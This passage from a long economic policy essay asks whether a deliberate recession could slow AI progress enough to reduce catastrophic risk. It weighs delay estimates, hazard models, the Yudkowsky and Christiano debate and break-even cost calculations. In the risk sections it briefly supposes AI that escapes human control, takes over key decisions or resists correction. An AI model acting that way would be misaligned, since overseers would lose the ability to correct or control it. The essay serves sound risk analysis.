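| Purchases fall like R&D (low estimate) | 5% | Two weeks | About $4 trillion |

The 77% cut is almost exactly what five successive 25% cuts would do to venture capital. So the year-long delay would be about right if AI companies responded like start-ups, but even the 2.4-month delay would be too long if they responded like large listed companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised a great deal of money from outside investors and could struggle if it ran out. But the largest buyers of chips are established companies with other income. That makes the shorter delays in the lower half of the table more plausible, although a financial panic could lead to a delay closer to the longer ones at the top.

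All four delay estimates assume that companies never make up the purchases they missed. If, once the recession ended, investors put in the money they had held back, compute could move back towards its earlier growth path, and later milestones would arrive less than 12 months late, or hardly late at all.

The estimates do not depend on how fast the time horizon grows, as long as its growth is proportional to that of compute. This helps because the measure is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it greatly exaggerates what AI can do in real work. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives the best models in September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes, which is based on OpenAI's internal data. If Naam is right, dangerous capabilities may be further away than the benchmarks suggest,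 but halving growth for two years would still delay them by a year.

### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute alone limits the search for better methods, so adding researchers, human or artificial, does not speed it up. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without needing more chips.

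The assumption looked less safe by November 2026, when OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the research its AI agents do. Researchers gave the agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents finished an estimated 46% of them in October, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

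OpenAI's staff still complained about the agents' judgment. In interviews, they said that humans came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

Agents can do a lot of research work without speeding up progress if the results still have to wait for experiments. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that progress itself had sped up, with Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If METR is right, the compute-only model can't account for this acceleration.

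This evidence warrants caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the estimated speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may instead have come from training models to reason at length. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced such models a year earlier, in 2024, and agents were not yet good enough to have caused that.

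Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes METR's result is correct and calculates from it that AI would have to multiply researchers' work by about four to nine to double overall progress. The multiplier has to exceed two because labor is only one input to better methods, which are only one input to capability. It may now be as high as ten because the easier ideas are gone.

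In a recession, researchers could keep improving methods while the supply of new chips slowed. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version of their model that includes human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which hardly changes the delay. But if AI made the effective amount of research labor grow tenfold a year, halving compute growth would slow progress by only about 26% under the same formula. The 12-month delay would shrink to about six months, at a cost of roughly $320 billion per month of delay.

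Labor probably couldn't grow that fast for two years, so the six-month figure is only a rough illustration. Agents also need chips. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a company short of compute would have to choose between running more agents and more experiments.

### Past downturns

None of the last three US recessions is a good test of how much a recession would slow AI, because AI either used little compute at the time or was easy to fund thanks to low interest rates.

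Funding for start-ups can collapse even in a mild recession. Venture capital in the United States fell by about four-fifths in the three years after the dot-com bust of 2000. But AI researchers at the time worked mostly in universities, on ordinary computers, and this was still largely true in 2008. American businesses cut their R&D by about 3% in 2009, yet deep learning, the approach behind today's models, had its breakthrough in 2012, in a system that a university team trained on two consumer graphics cards.

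AI advanced quickly in 2020 despite the recession. In May, a month after the recession reached its low point, OpenAI published GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. But the Fed had cut interest rates almost to zero, and people stuck at home were buying more from technology companies. A central bank that wanted to slow AI would have to keep rates high, and technology companies could not count on a similar surge in demand.

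The rate rises of 2022 and 2023 are a better test of the effect of high interest rates, although no recession followed. The Fed raised its rate from near zero to above 5%. Ma and Zimmermann report that venture capital fell by about 30% a year from its 2021 peak, while total R&D held steady. Investment in generative AI recovered in 2023, mainly because Microsoft, which had plenty of cash, put $10 billion into OpenAI when other investors were more nervous. Electrification also continued through the financial panics of 1893 and 1907, and computers spread during the high interest rates of the 1970s and 1980s.

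The fall in AI shares in November 2026 gives some idea of how companies behave when investors turn against AI. Five large technology companies were set to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Doubts had been growing since October, and as shares fell at the end of that month, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled that they would keep spending on data centres and chips (Kitson, 2026, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*).

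On 3 November, American voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centres. Two days later, a leading index of chipmakers' shares fell by as much as 11.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Shares in AI infrastructure were still falling on 25 November (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*).

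Investment forecasts changed within days. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst, who now expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. Ives thought that at least 10% of planned US AI data centres would never go ahead. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the capacity due in 2028 at risk. Ives still expected large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

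The companies reacted more mildly. Meta's president said all the largest data-centre companies were now considering whether to build outside the United States, and Microsoft was reportedly tightening its oversight of some neocloud projects, but neither is a cut in total spending. The episode is weaker evidence about a recession, because investors were reacting mainly to a political threat to data centres, whereas a recession would also reduce what customers can pay. It does suggest that a sharp fall in share prices affects plans two years ahead more than next year's budget.

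### More automation, and labs that would not slow

A recession could also speed up the use of AI. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that the long decline of routine jobs in the United States, such as clerical and assembly-line work, happened almost entirely during downturns. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn used online job advertisements in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* to show that employers raised their skill requirements more in the cities that the Great Recession hit hardest, and that their requirements were still higher in 2015. Firms and cities where requirements rose more also invested more in equipment, which suggests that employers used the recession to reorganise work around machines and more skilled staff.

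These studies concern the adoption of existing technology. A firm that replaces clerks with today's AI doesn't directly help build a more capable model, but it does pay an AI company for the service. If enough employers did this, AI revenue might hold up better than the rest of the economy, leaving AI companies with more money for research.

Governments can also keep spending when private investors stop. In 1982, while the United States was still in Volcker's recession, Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers for AI. The US Defense Department began a large AI programme in 1983. A government that saw AI as a military race would have little reason to cut its AI funding in a recession, and might buy chips that private companies could no longer afford.

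An American recession would affect foreign labs through weaker exports and more expensive dollar loans, but those with domestic or state funding might hardly slow down. Suppose the recession delays US labs by 12 months, and a foreign lab that was six months behind continues at its previous pace. The foreign lab would then reach each new level of capability six months before the US labs, and only six months later than the US labs would have reached it without the recession. The recession would therefore delay the most advanced AI in the world by six months, at a cost of about $330 billion per month of delay.

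## How much risk a delay removes

A month of delay can remove several percentage points of risk, remove almost none, or even add some, depending on when it comes and what people do with it.

### Two kinds of danger

Part of the danger comes from having a capable model in use. The model could act against its developers' intentions on any day, so the danger builds up the longer it runs. The other part comes from training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. This danger depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this distinction in 2014, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calls the two parts *state hazard* and *step hazard*.

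A hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazards over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe during the period is

1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The answer is a little under 12% because the catastrophe can only happen once. The gap widens as H grows, and H = 1.386 gives 75%. Halving H takes 25 points off a risk of 75%, but only about 5 points off a risk of 10%.

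Suppose, to use invented numbers, that today's best models carry a state hazard of 0.01 a month, the next generation takes ten months to build, and the step up to it carries a hazard of 0.1. Then H is 0.2 and the probability of catastrophe is 18%. If everyone works at half speed and nothing else changes, the state hazard adds up to 0.2 instead of 0.1 and the step hazard stays the same, so H rises to 0.3 and the probability to 26%. Slowing down helps only if the extra months make the models safer, if a hurried step is riskier than a slow one, or if developers never take the step.

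### Yudkowsky's argument for slower growth

Yudkowsky's 2013 case for slower growth was about using the extra months to make AI safer. It has four premises:

1. How the future goes depends on whether somebody builds friendly AI before somebody builds unfriendly AI.
2. The hardest part of friendly AI is probably theoretical: working out how a system can keep its goals while it rewrites itself. Each insight rests on the one before, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't halve the time.
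3. Developers can cobble unfriendly AI together from many separate pieces, so it gains more from having many teams at work at once. It also gains more from raw computing power.
4. Faster growth puts more people, money and computers into both kinds of work.

If all four hold, slower growth gives safety researchers more years to think before unfriendly AI arrives. Suppose friendly AI needs 20 insights in a row, each of which takes a year however many people work on it, while unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work in any order. Friendly AI then takes 20 years. An economy that supplies 40 units of work a year takes 25 years to produce unfriendly AI, so friendly AI arrives first. At 60 units a year, unfriendly AI arrives after about 17 years, before friendly AI is ready.

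Yudkowsky asked whether a good person should seize or avoid chances to help the economy grow. The question was partly personal, because he had some ideas for raising growth and felt reluctant to publish them. He did not propose deliberately slowing growth, and wrote that attempts to do so would probably have very small effects and that many would be risky.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that the argument depends on too many things being true at once. He listed five conditions: the type of AI matters most for the future; the relevant work is already under way; a theory of stable goals determines which type comes first; the need to work in sequence is the main obstacle to that theory; and a 1% change in this year's output noticeably changes how parallel the work is. Christiano saw no case for putting the chance of any of these above 50%, and he put the chance of all five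 at less than 1%. Even if all five were true, he guessed, a year with 1% more output would make the future only 0.002% worse. Multiplying that by 1% gives 0.00002%, and he thought the effect of growth on the risk of war would easily outweigh it.

Christiano also argued that growth should do more good than harm if people mostly aim at good things. Growth speeds up nearly everything people are trying to do, such as improving education and government, but it does less to speed up what nobody is trying to bring about, such as accidents, ageing and natural disasters.

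Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable, even the moon landing, by splitting one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes. He thought two of Christiano's five claims were the same claim and another was irrelevant, and he put the rest at odds between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 in favor. Multiplying these together gives the argument a probability of roughly 50% to 66%. He also said he was asking only whether growth helps or hurts, and conceded that its other good effects might reverse his answer.

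Christiano's point about the size of the effect is hard to dismiss for a recession, because a measure that costs $2.0 trillion needs to reduce risk substantially.

In another reply, Grace accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought growth would make research less parallel. If the economy grows while the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a working life. One researcher can then finish a series of steps that would otherwise have passed through several people, each of whom would have had to learn the subject from scratch. Other readers doubted that a slowdown would change the balance, since slowing both kinds of work in proportion only postpones the result. One reader expected people in a weak economy to accept more technological risk to restore growth, and to be less willing to listen to calls for caution.

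Yudkowsky was right that AI would gain a lot from raw computing power. But much safety research now consists of experiments on existing models. These experiments also need computing power, and AI agents can help run them. This weakens the contrast between slow theory and fast engineering that his argument depends on.

### The case that growth lowers risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They ask how speeding up all technologies together would affect the risk that any of them causes human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

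If the danger is all state hazard, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology. A catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed if the hazard never falls towards zero, but if it does fall, reaching the safe levels sooner lowers the total risk. Stopping is the worst choice, because the hazard then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The risk that year was perhaps much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

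Step hazard is harder to assess. Suppose the hazard at a given level of technology is proportional to the pace of progress raised to some power, ζ (zeta). The time spent at that level is proportional to 1 ÷ pace. So the cumulative hazard of passing through it is proportional to

pace^(ζ − 1)

This formula covers both kinds of danger, and halving the pace has very different effects depending on ζ.

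| ζ | What it would mean | Cumulative hazard at half the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All the danger is state hazard | Doubles |
| 0.5 | Hurrying adds a little danger | Rises by 41% |
| 1 | Each step carries a fixed risk | Stays the same |
| 2 | Hurried steps are much more dangerous | Halves |

People who want to slow AI often seem to have something like the last row in mind, and it may be right, but nobody has measured ζ for AI.

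Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that growth makes societies more willing to pay for safety. As people get richer, they value another dollar of consumption less and staying alive more. Risk could therefore rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution. In one of their examples, the hazard is 0.1% a year and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same method, spending one extra year at that hazard would lower the chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points.

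This argument is weaker when the danger comes quickly. If the most dangerous period of AI development lasts 18 months and the economy grows by 2% a year, people will be only 3% richer at the end of it, which is unlikely to change how much they will pay for safety.

The result also depends on protection advancing along with technology. In another of their examples, safety improves over time regardless of economic growth, and faster technological growth then reduces the chance of survival to zero. Yudkowsky's argument makes a similar assumption, since insights that have to come in sequence take years whether or not the economy grows. Slower growth therefore helps if protection depends mainly on the passage of time, but hurts if it depends on wealth and technology.

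A recession lowers the total state hazard if technology falls behind its old path for a few years and then rejoins it, as long as higher levels of technology are more dangerous. The world then spends more time at lower levels and less at higher ones. If technology never catches up, the total rises because the world spends longer at the levels it passes through during the recession.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a newer version of the work, concludes that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is not an argument against regulating AI. The 2024 version explicitly says so, and supports measures to reduce risk when they are well targeted and do little harm to technological progress in general, two conditions that a deliberate recession does not meet.

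### Learning first

Gan's model deals only with AI, and with what a delay achieves when a company uses it for safety work. It covers the period from when a leading lab's AI can do all software engineering to when the lab's AI beats the best human experts at virtually every mental task, which takes 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control.

The lab's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, half of it goes to making models more capable, 45% to serving customers and 5% to safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later model:

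hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × pace) × e^(−S)

A month of safety research with the usual 5% of compute lowers all later hazard by 8.3%. More compute helps, but with diminishing returns. If the lab gives safety research all of its compute, 20 times the usual share, knowledge grows only 2.74 times as fast. Half of the usual learning takes no dedicated compute because it comes from watching the models the lab already runs.

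Gan then sets a ceiling on the hazard of about 0.05 a month, shared among three companies, and requires that no level of capability arrive more than a year late, because a rival might overtake the lab. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to be halved nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all compute devoted to safety, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep to both limits.

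Gan looks most closely at a policy called "learn-then-replay". The lab first stops making its models more capable and puts all its compute into safety research for up to a year. Then it develops the same models it would have developed without the delay, at the same pace. After a year, the lab has four times as much compute because it has more chips, so work that would have taken half of its compute before the delay now takes one eighth. The rest can go to safety research or to customers.

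| Policy | Productivity of safety research (1 = Gan's assumption) | Risk of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years | Lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | None | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% | All |
| The same | 1 | 2% | 13% | All |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share the spare compute with customers | 1 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

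The five-year losses look small partly because compute grows so fast that, at full speed, customers would receive only about 7% of the five years' value in the first two years. A company that had to turn away every customer for two and a half years might not survive to deliver the rest, and the model leaves this out.

The inputs are judgments. The 18 months, the 75%, and a guess that a system of outside safety assessments would cut the risk to 40% all come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and works backwards from the 40% to get the 8.3% a month. Gan also cites other, much lower estimates of the danger. One forecasting group put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers had medians of 5% to 10%.

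Some results change a lot with the assumptions. If the dangerous period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the 12-month policy reduces five-year services by 43% rather than 13%. If half the safety knowledge becomes useless as models advance, even the productivity Gan assumes is too low for the policy to stay within both limits. The model also assumes that the lab complies and that regulators can tell safety research from other research, which is difficult in practice.

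The model is useful for showing how much the effect of a delay depends on how the time is used. Every row in the table below assumes a 12-month halt in capability at the start of the 18 months, and only what safety researchers do during the halt varies. The last two rows come from putting slower learning into Gan's formula.

| Safety research during a 12-month halt | Risk of catastrophe afterwards |
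|---|---|
| Takes over the compute that capability research was using | 15% |
| Carries on with its usual share | 40% |
| Loses all its compute, but still learns from existing models | 57% |
| Learns nothing | 76% |

In the first row, each month of delay removes five percentage points of risk on average. In the last row, the delay raises the risk slightly above 75% because the existing models stay in use for an extra year.

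### What a recession leaves for safety research

A recession delays AI capability but gives safety research only extra time, which has some value if researchers can use it as usual. Suppose the reference recession delays AI by 1.5 months, as it would if chip purchases fell by 15% for two years. If the whole delay came at the start of Gan's 18 months, it would cut the risk from 75% to about 70.5%. If the risk at full speed were 10%, the same delay would cut it by only about 1.1 percentage points.

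But a recession may also cut funding for safety research, and the cut could easily matter more than the delay. If safety research also falls by 15% for two years, it loses 3.6 months of work, while the delay adds only 1.5 months. Safety researchers would then have done less work by the time a dangerous model arrived than they would have without the recession. They would have done more only if the fall were less than about 6%.

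This happens because AI companies keep their chips and add more during a recession, while a researcher who loses a grant may stop work at once. With a longer delay, safety research could fall further before the recession did more harm than good. If compute growth halved and AI arrived 12 months late, safety research could fall by up to half before reaching that point.

Any forecast of safety budgets after a crash is a guess. Some safety work depends on donors whose wealth is in technology shares, and they might give less. A foundation with savings could keep funding it, or even hire people the labs had laid off. Safety teams inside the labs would probably keep some access to chips, but a company short of cash has a reason to favor work that brings in revenue.

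Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how companies make that choice. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or beat people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of winning, while safety lowers the chance that AGI leads to "doom" but slows the firm down.

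Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of doom once AGI arrives changes direction at a critical number of firms. When there are fewer firms than this, they expect to gain from achieving AGI. With more firms, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway because a catastrophe would hit them whoever caused it, so they might as well try to win. When there are few firms, more resources may make AGI safer because developers can spend more on safety alongside capability, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work.

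So if only a few companies are racing, a recession that makes them poorer could delay AGI but also make it more dangerous, whereas if many are racing, being poorer would make it safer. A recession would probably also reduce the number of firms, since it hits start-ups harder than large companies. In the model, dividing the same resources among fewer firms lowers the risk because each feels less pressure to put speed first.

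The model leaves open which case fits the real industry. There are only a handful of leading labs, which might suggest that cutting their resources would do harm. But some of their leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic while spending billions to build it, which is how firms behave in the crowded case.

### Why the timing matters

A month of delay is probably worth more in felipecalerof's "critical window", when models are close to a dangerous capability, than earlier. Researchers can then run better experiments and use capable AI to help, and their findings are less likely to be out of date by the time they matter. The window has no clear beginning, though, and felipecalerof thinks the value of time rises gradually as the danger gets closer.

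Staying there has drawbacks as well. felipecalerof points out that the longer a capable model exists, the more chances thieves have to steal it. Research on one generation of models also has diminishing returns, and at some point researchers need a stronger model to learn much more. This favors a slow advance over a complete stop.

Gan's results appear to conflict with this, because in the basic version of the model a halt is most valuable in the earliest month. If safety research continues as usual, halting in the first month lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points. The benefit then falls, and from about month 16 a halt does more harm than good, because the lab would be paused with a very dangerous AI model in use and few steps would remain for new knowledge to make safer. At full speed, about three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

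But Gan's model starts when AI can already do all software engineering, so even month 0 is close to danger by felipecalerof's standard. The model doesn't estimate how much risk a month of delay would remove if it came several years earlier.

Gan also tests what happens if safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and half of the early knowledge is lost. The best time to begin a 12-month halt then moves from the start to month 9. Waiting until then lowers the risk by 48 points, only three more than beginning at the start. Beginning too late is much worse than beginning too early. A lab that has to keep its hazard under a ceiling also has to begin the halt before the hazard exceeds that ceiling.

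Together, these arguments favor a delay that begins shortly before or after models become dangerous and ends before the most dangerous ones are in use. To cause such a delay with a recession, the Fed would have to start raising rates a year or more before it wanted AI to slow down, because companies order chips so far ahead. It would be relying on forecasts that are still very uncertain. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the length of the period that Gan models range from 9 to 18 months, and the 90th percentiles of the same forecasts range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

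## When the cost is worth paying

At the value American regulators usually put on a life, the reference recession would be worth its cost if it lowered everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points. Many estimates of AI risk are high enough to make a reduction of that size plausible. But this would only show that the recession was better than doing nothing, and a government that can slow AI in other ways has to compare it with those too.

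### The break-even calculation

The calculation uses the value of a statistical life, the price economists put on preventing one death. US agencies routinely use values of about $10 million or more (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*).

The *break-even risk reduction* is the fall in the probability of catastrophe at which a measure's benefit equals its cost. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, it is

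cost per person ÷ value of a statistical life

The reference recession costs about $5,900 per person. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, the recession is worth its cost when it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.059 percentage points ($5,900 ÷ $10 million). That is about 1 in 1,700, roughly the risk of death that American roofers face at work each year.

| Change to the calculation | Break-even risk reduction (percentage points) |
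|---|---|
| None | 0.059 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 0.12 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 0.039 |
| The catastrophe kills half the population | 0.12 |
| The recession costs as much as Volcker's | 0.09 to 0.18 |
| One future generation counts | 0.020 |
| A hundred future generations count | 0.0003 |

The last two rows follow Jones, who values a newborn's life at twice that of an average living American, since the average American is about 40 and has lived half their life. Adding one future generation as large as today's population therefore triples what is at stake. With a hundred generations, a measure that lowers the risk by one part in 340,000 is worth $5,900 a person. At that point almost any reduction in risk would pass the test, and a recession that raised the risk of war by the same tiny amount would fail it.

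Counting foreign lives also lowers the break-even figure. If each is valued at just $1 million, the figure falls to about 0.018 points, although that leaves out the recession's cost to people abroad.

### How large the risk would have to be

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the risk into four probabilities:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people;
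- p₂: it takes over the important decisions, and people can no longer interfere;
- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start;
- p₄: its goals are good at first but go wrong later, and it resists correction.

The probability of "doom", which here means extinction or permanent loss of human power, is

p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄)

If all four are 50%, the answer is about 19%. If AI never arrives, or arrives without taking over, this scheme has neither doom nor explosive growth. Growth explodes only if AI takes over and its goals stay good, an outcome the economists call "cornucopia".

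The table uses numbers that Growiec and Prettner chose to match estimates collected by PauseAI, a campaign group. The people named did not supply the four probabilities. The last column applies Gan's model to a 1.5-month delay, assuming safety research continues as usual.

| Whose estimate it resembles | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Chance of doom | Fall from a 1.5-month delay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
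| Yudkowsky | 95% | 100% | 100% | – | 95% | 2.1 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% | 4.1 |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 2.0 |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% | 0.04 |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.001 |

The first three estimates easily meet the 0.059-point threshold, while the superforecasters' estimate falls just short. On these assumptions, the recession is worthwhile only if the total risk is above about 0.5%. Someone who agrees with LeCun should reject the recession even if it would eliminate the risk, because that would be a reduction of only 0.01 points.

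The last column assumes a well-timed delay and steady funding for safety research, both of which favor the case for a recession. If that funding fell far enough for the risk to rise, no value of life would make the recession worthwhile.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

So far the only cost considered is lost output during the recession. But AI could also make people much richer, and some danger might be worth accepting for that.

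In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. To an average American today, a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. Accepting a 1% risk for 10% more consumption is a good trade until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, the coefficient of risk aversion, which also measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls.

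With γ = 1, the value of a year of life rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it goes from six to ten when consumption has multiplied by e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, by which time the chance of extinction has reached 33%. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. This reaches ten when c is 1.57, after only 4.5 years and a 4% risk. If the AI carries a 2% risk per year instead, people should not use it at all under either value of γ, because a year of life is already worth more than five.

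In a second version, people face a one-time risk when they adopt the AI. With γ = 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption, since a very rich person gains little from becoming richer. But if the AI also halves death rates, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

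Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the infinite-consumption case, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings no medical gains, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves death rates. The 91% figure is partly due to the assumption of a fixed birth rate, under which lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever.

Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious result. In their baseline, AI raises growth to 30% a year, people discount the future at 3%, and γ is 1.5. They find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. This limit rises to 45% with γ = 1 and falls to about 0.001% with γ = 2.

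Much of the difference from Jones comes from how they value life. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, where they set the value of living to zero. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Using Jones's figure of six years instead raises the acceptable risk in their baseline from 0.28% to about 16%.

Another result holds up better. With γ = 1, people who were certain to get the AI would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80%. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because consumption grows so fast that they would return to today's level within about seven years.

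### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In his later paper, Jones takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much people should spend on making it safer. They spend a share of their income for about ten years and then face a single risk of extinction, which is lower the more they have spent. At the best level of spending,

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending on safety. A $10 million value of life equals about 180 years of consumption at the American average of $56,000 a year. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, people should spend 1.8% as much on safety as on consumption (0.01 × 0.01 × 180).

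The full model starts with a 1% risk, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as well raises the optimal spending to 29.5%. When he varies the inputs over 10 million runs, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile in 65% of the runs. In 33% of them it is best to spend nothing, usually because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it.

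These amounts look too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The probable reason is that the model bases the fall in risk on ten years of spending but the cost on only one. If the cost covers all ten years, the best amount in the baseline is zero, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year.

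Jones's conclusion that at least 1% of GDP is justified therefore still holds for someone who accepts the median risk estimates of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. It does not hold in most of the runs, which all assume a risk of 2% or less. Jones also uses COVID-19 as a benchmark, because Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. He sees little reason, though, to think that 4% was the right amount.

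### What a delay postpones

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

Suppose people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone, x, satisfied

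(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below 97%. If it gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be 33%.

Delaying the launch of superintelligence can still be worthwhile if the risk is high enough. In the tables of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8.1 months without discounting, or 2.6 years with a 3% discount rate. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years without discounting. At 5%, waiting isn't worthwhile. Bostrom generally favors moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing briefly before its full release, when researchers can test the real system.

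The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives them 40 more years on average, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive, and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he lists recession among the ways a pause could backfire, because people who expect less from the future may fight harder over what there is.

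The break-even calculation can include these deaths. About five million people die each month, or 0.06% of humanity. If AI would eventually prevent nearly all deaths, each month of delay has to lower the risk of catastrophe by an extra 0.06 percentage points. For a 1.5-month delay, the break-even figure rises from 0.06 to 0.15 points. For a 12-month delay, it rises to about 0.8 points, nearly all of it because of the postponed medicine. These are upper limits, since AI may prevent only some deaths and other research may prevent some of the same ones.

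A delay also postpones economic growth. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculates how much AI must raise productivity for technology companies' investment to pay off. It estimates that AI will add about 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030 in a moderate scenario and at least 40 in an extreme one. Postponing a 5% gain by a month costs about $140 billion, and a 40% gain $1.1 trillion. A 1.5-month delay would therefore add between $210 billion and $1.7 trillion to the recession's $2.0 trillion cost. These estimates reflect what companies expect from AI, and companies can be badly wrong about future profits.

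### Small risks and extinction

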